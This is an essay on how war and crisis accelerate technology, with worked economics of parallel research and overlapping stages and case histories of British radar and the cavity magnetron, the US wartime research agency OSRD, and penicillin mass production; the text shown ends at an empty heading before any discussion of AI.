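# Technologies accelerated by war and crisis, and what they imply for AI

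## What it means for a crisis to speed up a technology

Wars and other emergencies sometimes bring a technology into use much sooner than ordinary research and commerce would have. The best-known cases come from the Second World War, when the Allied governments took radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb from laboratory results to practical use within a few years, and from 2020, when the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in under a year. A shock is an outside event, such as a war, the loss of a supply or a pandemic, that suddenly raises the value of having a technology soon. Governments often respond with a crash program, an organized effort that accepts high cost and waste to reach a technical goal as fast as possible.

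It is hard to estimate how much time a crisis saved, partly because developing a technology involves several different jobs, and a crisis rarely speeds up all of them.

### Four stages

Someone first has to demonstrate the principle behind a technology. Then engineers build a working prototype, factories mass-produce it, and users learn to get good results from it. Once the principle has been demonstrated, the technology is within reach, meaning that mainly engineering, testing and production remain.

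Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), used a finer division. The OSRD was the civilian agency that ran most US wartime research from 1941. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reproduces his list, which runs from primary research through trial production and field tests to maintenance, tactics and training. Much of the list concerns what happens after the invention works.

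A crisis can speed up one stage of a technology and not the others. In the case of malaria, the Second World War sped up the use of an existing drug. In 1942 Japan seized Java and cut off nearly all of the US supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD supported a search for substitutes that tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One product of that search, chloroquine, transformed malaria treatment after the war but came too late to matter during it. The troops relied instead on atabrine, a German drug sold around the world before the war. Its side effects had made soldiers unwilling to take it and generals unwilling to make them. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered its use, and by 1944 malaria cases had fallen sharply.

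### Speedup and the counterfactual date

The speedup is the time a technology would have taken without the shock, divided by the time it actually took. If a device arrives four years after a shock and would otherwise have taken twelve, the speedup is 3 and the device arrives eight years sooner.

A crisis can correctly be said to have sped up a technology by different amounts, depending on when the measurement starts. Suppose a technology needs ten years of research and then five years to build up production, and a war that breaks out once the research is done cuts those five years to one. The speedup is a factor of 5 if measured from the outbreak of war, but only about 1.4 if measured from the first experiment, because the whole process takes eleven years instead of fifteen.

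A worse problem is that nobody can observe the counterfactual date, when the technology would have arrived without the shock. It has to be estimated, and as the economist Scherer (1966) remarked in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, researchers can seldom repeat a development project under controlled conditions. The device that took four years has a speedup of 2 if it would have taken eight years in peacetime, and 5 if it would have taken twenty.

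Independent inventors elsewhere are probably the most useful evidence for narrowing the range, provided that the shock did not reach them too. If people in a country at peace were closing in on the same result, the counterfactual date cannot have been much later. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* suggests that such coincidences should be expected, because much of the knowledge behind any advance is public, so when a problem is "in the air", its solutions are as well. Evidence from rival countries is less useful because they were usually fighting the same war. A German project of 1942 shows what another government could do under pressure, which is weak evidence about what would have happened in 1942 had there been peace.

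Pre-war schedules record when informed people expected a technology to be ready. If the planners were optimistic, their dates will be too early and the speedup will look too small. Comparisons with similar peacetime projects avoid that bias because they use how long the work actually took, but people can disagree about which projects are similar.

Crises also slow technologies down, and any estimate of their effect has to allow for this. Alexander Fleming reported the effect of penicillin on bacteria in 1929, and a laboratory at Oxford purified it in 1939. With Britain under attack, the Oxford group could not get British drug companies to make enough for human tests, so in 1941 one of its leaders, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help. A fair estimate of how penicillin would have developed without the war has to remove both this delay and the later wartime funding for mass production.

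### Parallel approaches

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls three ways a crash program can save time, which he and Merton Peck described in a 1962 book on weapons development. A manager can assign more talented people, with diminishing returns. The manager can also fund several rival methods for the same goal at once (parallel approaches) or start a later stage before an earlier one has finished (overlapping stages).

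The case for parallel approaches rests on a short calculation. Let each approach have a probability *p* of working. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If four approaches each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Each added approach helps less than the one before. The second adds 24 percentage points, while the fourth adds fewer than 9. Scherer gives an example of ten approaches with a 20% chance each, which together have an 89% chance of at least one success. A funder could reach the same 89% by trying them one after another, but in the worst case that would take ten times as long.

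Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose all four approaches rely on the same belief about the underlying physics, and there is a 25% chance that the belief is false and they all fail. If each approach still has a 40% chance of success overall, it has about a 53% chance when the belief is true. The probability of at least one success then drops from 87% to about 71%. Adding more approaches that rely on the same belief cannot raise it above 75%.

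In practice, different approaches to the same problem are likely to share causes of failure. Scherer observed that when one organization runs all the approaches, they tend to follow the line of thought its scientific leaders favor. Coordination can counter this tendency. In the malaria program, OSRD surveyed the candidate compounds and distributed them among laboratories so that the search covered the whole field with little needless duplication.

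Rival approaches can also hinder each other. OSRD backed attempts to synthesize penicillin while other agencies were urging companies to build plants for growing it from mold. According to one account that Gross and Sampat cite, the possibility that synthesis would make those plants obsolete slowed investment in them. For some problems, one path is better than several. Radar developed more sequentially, with each version improving on the last. LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023) describes OSRD as funding parallel efforts on its most uncertain and valuable problems, most famously the rival enrichment methods for the atomic bomb.

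### Overlapping stages

Overlapping the stages of development saves time but requires spending money before anyone knows whether the spending is needed. If a government builds a $500 million plant a year before trial results arrive, for a product with a 30% chance of success, the plant has a 70% chance of being useless. The expected cost of having production ready a year earlier is therefore 0.7 × $500 million, or $350 million, in wasted spending.

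The year gained has value only if the product works, so the government is paying an expected $350 million for a 30% chance of gaining it. That makes sense if the year is worth more than $350 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.2 billion. The bet would be reckless for an ordinary product but worthwhile in a pandemic that costs billions of dollars a week, which is the reason for building vaccine factories before trial results are in. The bet improves if the plant can make something else when the first product fails.

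Combining the two methods multiplies the waste. Suppose a government builds a $500 million plant for each of four independent candidates, each with a 40% chance of working. It spends $2 billion and will need at most one of the plants. It has an 87% chance of saving the year, and its expected waste is almost $1.6 billion.

### What speed costs

In the 1950s, Richard Nelson and other economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked on this problem. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson concluded that parallel development is most suitable when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. He illustrated the point with a fighter aircraft in a 1961 article.

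Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good or poor, with a 40% chance that it is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force completes a good design if it has one and a poor one otherwise. The table follows from these assumptions. Its last row is an alternative that Scherer added, in which the air force builds a second or third prototype only if the earlier ones prove poor.

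| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 at once | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 at once | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
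| Up to 3, one after another | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes costs less and takes less time than building one. Adding more than two saves further time but raises the cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best choice is to build three at once. If a war raised that figure to $3 million, the best choice would be four. Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest plan but also the slowest.

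Scherer generalized the tradeoff in 1966. A funder who spreads approaches over time can skip the later ones if an early one succeeds. Running them all at once gives up that saving, and the expected cost rises at an increasing rate as the schedule shortens. Running all the approaches in one round costs about 1.4 times as much as spreading them over 25 rounds if the funder wants a 50% chance of success, 3 times as much for a 95% chance, and 4.3 times as much for a 99% chance. Going slowly also lets the funder use what is learned from a failed attempt to improve the next one. But the more a solution is worth per year, the more approaches a funder should run at the same time. A crisis suddenly raises that worth, so some wartime spending that looks extravagant is justified under Scherer's model.

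General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted to economists in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was partly right. Overhead costs add up for as long as a project runs, and in Nelson's example, moving from one prototype to two saves both time and money. A crisis may therefore speed up a project at no extra cost if it was slow for no good reason in peacetime.

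### Are crises a special case for research policy?

The standard economic case for public research funding goes back to Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who argued around 1960 that private firms spend too little on research because its results are uncertain and others can copy them. The usual remedy is public money, above all for basic science. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) argue that this framework is a poor guide in an emergency, when the aim is to end the crisis rather than advance technology in general. Spending too much is then a smaller mistake than spending too little. Officials have to coordinate researchers, fund redundant efforts, build capacity before they know it will be needed, and get the product into use. They must rely mostly on basic research that has already been done.

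Gross and Sampat concede much of the argument that a crisis only increases quantities already found in economic models, such as urgency and benefits. The argument seems right for parallel approaches, since the best number of them already rises with benefits in Scherer's model. It is less convincing for production and adoption, which standard models generally leave to the market. Those models have no rule for how much factory space to build, or for how many candidates, before anything works. The $1.2 billion threshold in the plant example is a crude substitute for such a rule.

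### The cases people remember

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from famous successes, so it is prone to selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that were noticed because of how they turned out. Suppose there are twenty crash programs, all urgent, well funded and full of rival approaches, and five succeed. If historians write mainly about those five, readers will find urgency, money and rival approaches in every case and may conclude that this combination leads to success, even though it failed in fifteen of the twenty programs.

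The literature is open to this error. Scherer acknowledges that there is "no systematic evidence" on how widely organizations use parallel approaches, then supposes that the best-known cases are fairly typical. His examples include Thomas Edison's lamp filament, nylon and the atomic bomb, all of which worked. Gross and Sampat say it is an open question whether there are failed crisis programs to learn from. The wartime record is also slanted, because much of it comes from people who ran the programs and wanted to promote their views on postwar science policy.

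Failures can be found even within successful programs. The wartime search for synthetic penicillin had an urgent military customer, the backing of OSRD, nine companies, two universities and scientists who promised results within months. It produced no usable process before the war ended, and few people remember it because penicillin was successfully produced from mold instead.

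## Radar, 1935 to 1945

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. The idea was already old when governments began to need it. The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented a way of detecting ships by reflected radio waves in 1904, and by the early 1930s researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan had thought of using it to detect aircraft. In 1931 two engineers at a British Army signals laboratory, W. A. S. Butement and P. E. Pollard, built a prototype that sent out short pulses and measured distance by timing their return. An echo from 150 kilometres away arrives after a thousandth of a second. The War Office showed no interest, and few people outside the laboratory heard of the device.

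### Chain Home

Fear of bombing changed the official attitude. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the bomber would always get through. Air exercises two years later seemed to prove him right, as 70% of the bombers in mock raids on London reached their targets even when the defending fighters knew where and when they would come. In November 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee on air defence under the scientist Henry Tizard. The ministry also asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio research station, whether a radio "death ray" could work. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but he remembered a Post Office report of aircraft disturbing radio reception and suggested using radio to detect bombers instead.

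A proposed £10,000 grant depended on a successful demonstration, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. On 26 February 1935, a Heyford bomber flew back and forth near a BBC short-wave transmitter at Daventry while Watson-Watt and Wilkins watched a receiver. They detected the bomber up to 8 miles away. By mid-May, a team of four had moved to Orford Ness on the Suffolk coast. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, the range there grew from 17 miles to 40 by July. By the end of the year it was about 100 miles.

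The coastal network that followed, Chain Home, had the highest priority and almost unlimited money. But it relied on no new radio techniques, according to Radar Pages' *The Chain Home radar system*. Fixed aerials on tall masts sent pulses over a wide area of sky at a wavelength of about 12 metres. According to Air of Authority, a history of RAF organization, the network had nineteen stations by August 1939, and German radar of the time was better in many ways.

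Britain's advantage lay in how it used the equipment, and that took practice. In an early air exercise the stations plotted the approaching aircraft, but nobody acted on the plots because the RAF had no effective system for assessing and passing them on. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, a second exercise in 1937 secured the future of the chain. By the summer of 1940 the RAF had linked stations, control rooms and fighters into one system. Most of this work came before the war, in response to the shock of German rearmament. Britain went from the Daventry test to a working network in four and a half years.

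### Why shorter wavelengths mattered

An antenna concentrates radio waves into a beam. The width of the beam in radians is roughly

wavelength ÷ antenna width

A one-metre dish gives a beam about 6 degrees wide at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of the airborne sets Britain was testing in 1939, the same dish gives a beam about 86 degrees wide, which is barely directional. Chain Home would have needed an antenna 120 metres wide to produce a 6-degree beam.

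A wide beam was a serious handicap for airborne radar because it also reached the ground. The strong echo from the ground directly below, at a distance equal to the aircraft's altitude, hid the weak echo of any target farther away than that. A night fighter at 10,000 feet could therefore detect only targets less than two miles away.

Engineers understood the remedy but had no adequate source of short waves. Transmitter power and receiver sensitivity both fell steeply at wavelengths below about 1.5 metres, according to *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron* (Redhead, 2001). *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes US Army trials in 1934 in which a 9-centimetre source of about 2.5 watts detected a ship half a mile away. Two years later the Army's researchers gave up on such short waves for lack of power. Longer range required far more power because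 the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Other things being equal, ten times the range takes ten thousand times the power.

### Birmingham, November 1939 to February 1940

Mark Oliphant, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, set a target of 1 kilowatt of radio power at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. His group, working under an Admiralty contract, put most of its effort into the klystron, a recent American tube that passes a beam of electrons through hollow metal resonators. John Randall and Henry Boot, who had a minor job on detectors, needed a source of microwaves (radio waves roughly 10 centimetres long) for their tests. They designed a new one in one afternoon in November 1939.

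Randall and Boot's device was a magnetron, a vacuum tube in which a magnet controls the flow of electrons. A hot cathode runs down the middle of a copper block that serves as the anode. A high voltage pulls electrons from the cathode toward the block, and the magnetic field bends their paths so that they circle the cathode. They put six round cavities in the block, each opening onto the central space through a narrow slot. Each cavity resonates at a frequency that depends on its size, like a bottle when air blows across its mouth.

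The oscillating electric fields at the slots slow some electrons down and speed others up. The slowed electrons give up energy to the waves and spiral outward to the block, while the others fall back onto the cathode. *On Tomonaga's Theory of Split-Anode Magnetrons* (Dittrich, 2018) explains that the circling electrons bunch into rotating spokes. The spokes keep feeding energy to the cavities as long as they pass from one slot to the next in half a cycle, which at a wavelength of 10 centimetres is a sixth of a billionth of a second. A wire loop in one cavity carries the power out.

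The first model of the cavity magnetron ran on 21 February 1940. It had wax seals and a vacuum pump that had to stay on continuously, and it produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres, about ten times as much as Oliphant's klystrons. The magnetron had been a minor project, which Oliphant had ended up running in parallel with the klystrons partly by accident.

### What GEC changed

Eric Megaw, the leading British expert on magnetrons, worked at the Wembley laboratory of the British General Electric Company (GEC). He saw the Birmingham device on 10 April. In *The Development of the British Cavity Magnetron*, Ciardiello reconstructs the next four months from the laboratory director's diary, a surviving prototype and Megaw's 1946 account.

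| | Birmingham, February 1940 | GEC, late June 1940 | GEC, August 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavities | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Vacuum | Wax seals and a running pump | Permanently sealed | Permanently sealed |
| Cooling | Water | Air | Air |
| Cathode | Tungsten wire | Thick oxide-coated cylinder | Thick oxide-coated cylinder |
| Magnet | Large electromagnet | 6-pound permanent magnet | 6-pound permanent magnet |
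| Output | 400 W, continuous | About 3 kW in pulses (10 kW with an electromagnet) | 5 to 10 kW in pulses |

The power figures are not quite comparable, because a radar transmits in bursts and listens in between, so the strength of each burst matters more than the average. In GEC's tests the tube was on for 30 millionths of a second, 50 times a second, so 10-kilowatt pulses averaged only 15 watts. The current requirement was harder to meet. When Megaw first saw the Birmingham device, it ran at 7,000 volts and drew 0.15 amperes. The GEC tube ran at about 8,000 volts and drew 8 amperes in each pulse, more than fifty times as much.

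A tungsten wire could not release that many electrons. The solution came from Henri Gutton, an engineer at a Paris radio company, who had put a large oxide-coated cathode into a different kind of magnetron and obtained pulses of 1 kilowatt at 16 centimetres. His colleague Maurice Ponte brought two samples to Wembley on 8 May 1940, two days before Germany attacked France. The French had promised them in June 1939, but the outbreak of war delayed them for most of a year.

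Engineers had expected the electrons that fall back onto the cathode to ruin an oxide coating. Megaw's tests on the French tubes suggested that these electrons helped, since each one knocks several new electrons out of the oxide. He still hedged by building his first two tubes with different cathodes. Once running, the oxide version gave the same output with the heater off.

The design went from six cavities to eight to suit the 6-pound magnet, which supplied a field of about 1,000 oersteds (a unit of magnetic field strength). Under a design rule that Megaw had used before the war, the field a magnetron needs at a given wavelength is inversely proportional to its number of cavities, so the change should cut the required field by a quarter, from about 1,400 oersteds to 1,050. Ciardiello dates the decision to a committee meeting on 17 July and the first eight-cavity tubes to around the end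 of that month, with the six-cavity design kept in reserve. The chamber of a Colt revolver, which happened to be the right size, served as an improvised drill guide for copies of the six-cavity tube.

### The Tizard Mission and the Radiation Laboratory

Britain lacked the factories to exploit the magnetron. Tizard proposed giving the country's military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production, and Winston Churchill gave final approval on 9 August. The physicist Edward Bowen showed one of the eight-cavity magnetrons to American officials in Washington on 19 September. It produced a thousand times as much power as the US Navy's klystrons, which then gave about 10 watts according to Grant's *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar*.

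Bell Telephone Laboratories ran the tube on 6 October. An X-ray then showed eight cavities, although the British drawings had six. This caused some suspicion until Megaw explained by telephone that he had changed the design. The National Defense Research Committee, the forerunner of OSRD, ordered thirty copies. It also backed a new center for microwave radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Radiation Laboratory, which had its first five magnetrons from Bell by 2 December.

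On 7 March 1941, barely a year after the Birmingham experiment, an MIT radar set in a bomber detected ships at 10 miles and a submarine at 4. That month the British corvette HMS *Orchis* began sea trials of the first naval set, which could track a surfaced submarine at 4,000 yards.

Magnetron radar took longer to reach aircraft. Night fighters had it in early 1942, and H2S, which showed bomber crews a map of the ground through cloud, entered service in 1943. Some of the delay was deliberate, because Britain wanted to keep the magnetron secret and would not let aircraft carry it over Germany. Bernard Lovell, a physicist who worked on H2S, estimated in *My paper on the story of the magnetron* that this policy delayed the radar by six months. The Germans turned out to have known about the magnetron already.

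Two British companies made about 2,000 magnetrons in 1941. They drilled each anode from solid copper, which was slow. The American firm Raytheon learned to punch thin copper discs to shape, stack them and braze them together, and eventually made 2,400 magnetrons a day. The Allies had produced well over a million by the end of the war. Brittain puts US spending on radar at more than $2 billion. The design also improved in September 1941, when researchers at Birmingham made the first tubes with wires joining alternate segments of the anode. The wires steadied the frequency and, in one comparison, raised efficiency from 12% to 55%.

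### Who had the cavity magnetron before 1940?

Others had designed cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot. Arthur Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories applied for a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934. In Leningrad in 1936 and 1937, N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov got 300 watts at a wavelength of about 9 centimetres from a four-cavity copper block. In April 1939 Shigeru Nakajima of the Japan Radio Company had an eight-cavity tube that produced 500 watts at 10 centimetres, more than Randall and Boot got in Birmingham ten months later. Engineers at the German firm Telefunken had also patented cavity designs.

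Griffiths writes in *The History Column* that other countries invented the cavity magnetron but did not pursue it. That fits Bell and Leningrad, but not Japan, where the work continued throughout the war. Samuel's design at Bell had no good way of getting the power out. The Soviet team could not raise the power without burning the cathode. It published its results in 1940 and seems not to have contributed to any Soviet radar.

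Grant answers the claims of priority by pointing out that nobody in 1939 had a compact, pulsed magnetron that gave 10 kilowatts at 10 centimetres and could be made in quantity. This is true of the engineering, but someone had demonstrated the principle by 1937, so the device was within reach before the war. Randall and Boot almost certainly did not know of the earlier cavity designs, but they knew the klystron's resonators and had read the theory of rotating electron clouds that K. Posthumus of the Dutch company Philips published in 1935. Researchers in at least twelve countries had studied magnetrons by then. With so much in print, it is not surprising that several groups arrived at the same copper-block design.

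### Germany and Japan

Redhead writes that Germany did no work on cavity magnetrons before 1939. But a 2013 article by Yves Blanchard and two co-authors, reprinted by Ciardiello, cites the Telefunken patents and a 1943 German report that traces the principle to Leningrad. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since a company can patent a device without building a working transmitter, but Germany's problem was clearly not ignorance of the idea.

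In February 1940, the month the magnetron first ran in Birmingham, Hermann Göring ordered German radar developers to concentrate on longer wavelengths. Lovell recalled the head of Fighter Command similarly urging his laboratory to get on with 1.5-metre sets. The laboratory's deputy head, W. B. Lewis, persuaded his superior to let a small group continue working on centimetre waves anyway. Germany caught up only after a British bomber carrying H2S radar crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943 and German engineers copied the magnetron inside.

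Germany neglected the prototype, but Japan got much further by its own efforts. In 1941 the Japan Radio Company built an all-metal magnetron with a permanent magnet, very like the GEC tube except that it was water-cooled. Japan never produced it in any quantity, which Redhead attributes to shortages of magnet material and factory space. Brittain adds that the army and navy cooperated poorly and that Japan had no central laboratory like the one at MIT.

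### How much time the war saved

It is hard to estimate how much the threat of bombing sped up Chain Home, because without it Britain might never have built a radar network. The War Office had turned down pulse radar in 1931. Peacetime customers wanted more modest devices, such as the obstacle detector that Gutton's team installed on the liner *Normandie* in 1935 to warn of icebergs.

The war sped up the engineering of the cavity magnetron, whose principle predates the war. Birmingham and GEC went from a laboratory device to one fit for an aircraft in less than six months. Before the war, Gutton had needed about five years to reach pulses of 300 watts, and the Leningrad team was stuck on its cathode for about three. If the British step would also have taken three to five years in peacetime, the war made it roughly 7 to 11 times faster. That is probably an overestimate, because Megaw started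 with Gutton's results. On the same assumption, the whole development from Samuel's patent application in 1934 was only about 1.4 to 1.8 times faster.

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, wrote in his diary that the British disclosure let America start "two years ahead of where we were", repeating the view of Alfred Loomis, who chaired the American microwave committee. That figure measures how much the disclosure helped America, not how much the war sped up radar. Blanchard and his co-authors put the Allied lead over German radar at two or three years, but this doesn't measure the war's effect either, because both sides were fighting.

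Manufacturing probably gained the most. The war may have brought mass production of magnetrons forward by more than twenty years, because civilians had no use for a million of them until microwave ovens became common.

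## American wartime research and mass-produced penicillin, 1940 to 1945

The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was only a few months old when it ordered copies of the British magnetron in the autumn of 1940. Before then, the federal government had paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Its total science budget for 1940 was about $69 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

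### From a one-page proposal to an agency

On 12 June 1940, as France was collapsing, Vannevar Bush took President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was formally created on 27 June. Gross and Sampat recount that it began with eight members, no other staff and money from the President's discretionary budget.

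At its first meeting, on 2 July, the committee decided to pay universities and companies to do the research rather than do it itself. Earlier plans for large-scale government funding had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability, but the prospect of war forced a settlement. That summer the committee surveyed universities about their staff and equipment. It placed more than 200 contracts in its first year. By October 1941 the work had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

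The NDRC's job ended once research had shown that a device was practical, which left development to the military. It also did no medical research, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle wounds in nearly every earlier war. An executive order of 28 June 1941 created OSRD to fill both gaps. Bush ran it, Congress funded it, and a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR) worked alongside the NDRC.

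Spending rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after. By the middle of 1946, OSRD had spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, roughly $348 million of it in the last three years. The agency stayed small, with 1,500 people at its peak.

### How OSRD saved time

A small group of NDRC specialists drafted each weapons proposal, with a plan, likely contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted at weekly meetings and Bush made the final decision, so a review could take less than a week. OSRD then sent the contractor a letter of intent, and work usually began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Waiting two months for a signature would have stretched a six-month project to eight.

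Contractors agreed to study a stated problem and report by a set date, but they chose their own methods. OSRD also covered overhead, at rates Gross and Sampat give as 50% for universities and 100% for firms, to encourage contractors to lend their best people.

Patents were harder to settle. The NDRC's first contracts let the committee decide who would own any invention, and several firms refused to sign. They would be lending their best staff at cost, often in fields where they had spent their own money for years, and the government might license the results to their competitors. After long negotiations, the NDRC wrote a second clause, the "long form", which gave the contractor the first right to patent and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free license for military use. OSRD kept the original clause, the "short form", for medical research and for projects where the government supplied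 much of the equipment and staff, such as MIT's Radiation Laboratory.

Besides funding parallel approaches, OSRD helped get new devices produced and used. One office found manufacturers to make test batches, which could be a single radar set or thousands of rockets. Military testers often misused new devices or drew the wrong conclusions from a trial, so OSRD began sending scientists to the front with the devices. The scientists helped with training and tried to stop soldiers from giving up on a device after one failure or using it for jobs it could not do.

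One product of this system was the proximity fuze, a radio device small enough to fit in an artillery shell and tough enough to survive being fired, which detonated the shell near its target. In a foreword to Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), the official history of OSRD, Bush wrote that the idea looked absurd at first and would never have got through conventional channels.

It is hard to say how much each of these rules contributed, because there was almost no earlier federal contracting to compare them with. OSRD also had advantages that a contract could not provide, including an effectively unlimited budget, direct access to the President, and scientists whose friends and relatives were in uniform.

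### What went badly

The Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a competitor, and Bush had to win over other Navy offices to get around the laboratory. OSRD's divisions fought over projects that crossed their boundaries, such as aiming guns by radar. Military liaison officers changed posts so often that relationships with the services suffered.

Research spending was highly concentrated. MIT received 23% of OSRD's spending and the California Institute of Technology 17%. The top ten universities together received over 61%, and the top ten firms 12.5%. Ten states accounted for 94% of NDRC spending. This was largely deliberate, because OSRD chose contractors that needed the fewest new staff and buildings. Its leaders expected complaints and accepted them for the sake of speed.

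By the end of May 1943, OSRD had acknowledged ten deaths connected with its work, according to the National Archives magazine Prologue. CMR's contractors sometimes tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions, which current rules would forbid. Wartime medicine moved faster partly because of such practices, and later programs should not copy them.

### Penicillin before Peoria

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold had killed bacteria on one of his culture plates. He found that the liquid in which the mold grew did not harm rabbits or white blood cells, but he did not try it on infected animals. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that penicillin was unstable and hard to separate from the mold. Few people paid attention to Fleming's discovery for a decade.

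The Oxford group that purified penicillin included Howard Florey, the biochemist Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley, who worked out how to extract the drug and measure its strength. In August 1940 the group reported tests on mice infected with streptococcus, and by early 1941 it had enough penicillin to try on six patients, but too little to give them adequate doses (Short, 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*).

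The mold needs air, so the Oxford group grew it on the surface of shallow liquid in about 400 ceramic vessels that Heatley designed. Output therefore depended on surface area. If the liquid is 2 centimetres deep, matching the volume of one 7,000-gallon tank takes about 1,300 square metres of trays, about the area of five tennis courts.

### Deep tanks

The alternative was to grow the mold throughout a deep tank. Operators had to force in air and stir vigorously without letting in other microbes or breaking up the cells. Bud (2011), in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, shows that chemists had worked on this for more than a decade before the war. They wanted to make gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner, and citric acid, a flavoring and preservative.

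Konrad Bernhauer, a chemist in Prague, published a fermentation process for gluconic acid in 1927. Pfizer, then a small Brooklyn company that made citric acid, began submerged fermentation of gluconic acid in 1929, in flasks of about a liter. By 1933, a US Department of Agriculture group that included Andrew Moyer was bubbling air under pressure through bottles of mold. Early results were poor. In one German experiment, a submerged culture converted 19% of its sugar in 40 days, while a shallow layer converted 90%.

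Historians disagree about how far Pfizer had got with deep-tank fermentation. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, says the company made citric acid in deep tanks from 1923. Bud says it tried deep tanks, failed and used trays instead. Bud's account seems more likely, since Pfizer's 1931 patent application for gluconic acid still describes work in small flasks.

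Florey and Heatley reached the United States in July 1941. A friend of Florey's at Yale introduced them to a government microbiologist, who sent them to Moyer's group, by then at a new laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Moyer quickly raised the penicillin yield by feeding the mold corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of corn processing.

The Peoria researchers also looked for better molds in soil, food and spoiled produce. Nearly all the *Penicillium* strains they tested made some penicillin, but very few matched the best already in use, according to *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum*. The best new strain came from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market. Researchers then improved it by repeatedly causing random mutations and keeping the most productive descendants.

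### Getting companies to build

In late 1941 CMR brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together and urged them to produce penicillin. The companies were reluctant because yields were low and costs high. Penicillin was also a known molecule, so they could hope to patent little more than manufacturing processes. According to Short, the Peoria yield data released that December overcame most of the resistance. MIT Technology Review reports that ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, several company heads agreed to pool their efforts.

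Even then, Pfizer feared that it would spend millions on deep tanks and somebody else would find a cheaper method, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*. The company went ahead in early 1943, buying an old ice factory in Brooklyn and fitting it out partly with second-hand equipment. It had a 7,000-gallon fermenter by that autumn. In March 1944 it opened the full plant, with 14 fermenters of 9,000 gallons each, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

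Private companies took on much of the financial risk. According to figures that Swann cites, thirteen built their plants entirely with their own money, four had full government funding and two had a mixture. These are counts of companies, not dollars, so the government's share of the cost may have been larger than its share of the plants. The War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, got equipment for the companies, and officials negotiated protection from antitrust law so that the companies could share results.

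The Army provided the demand. HistoryNet reports that pilot studies in the spring of 1943 persuaded it to buy 150 million units a week, or about 650 million a month. Time's *Penicillin Production* implies that the whole country made only 400 million units in May 1943, since it put output in May 1944 at 100 billion, 250 times as much as a year earlier.

| Year | US penicillin output | Patients it could treat, at 1 million units each |
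|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million units a month | 10 a month |
| 1942 | 40 million units a month | 40 a month |
| 1943 | 21 billion units | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,633 billion units | 1.6 million |
| 1945 | 7,052 billion units | 7.1 million |

The first two rows come from Gross and Sampat and the rest from HistoryNet. Gross and Sampat also give a monthly figure of 425 million units for December 1943, but this is hard to reconcile with the annual total and is probably from the middle of that year. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1, so the cost of a typical course of treatment fell from about $200 to less than $10.

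OSRD itself spent about $2.4 million on natural penicillin, most of it on clinical testing to find out how to use the drug. While penicillin was scarce, CMR controlled the supply for civilian trials and gave the drug free to hospitals that sent back detailed case reports, eventually on more than 10,000 patients. British Army doctors in Cairo learned that treating wounds weeks after the injury was far too late, and moved their trials to hospitals near the front. By D-Day, in June 1944, there was enough penicillin for all the Allied wounded.

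### The molecule nobody could make

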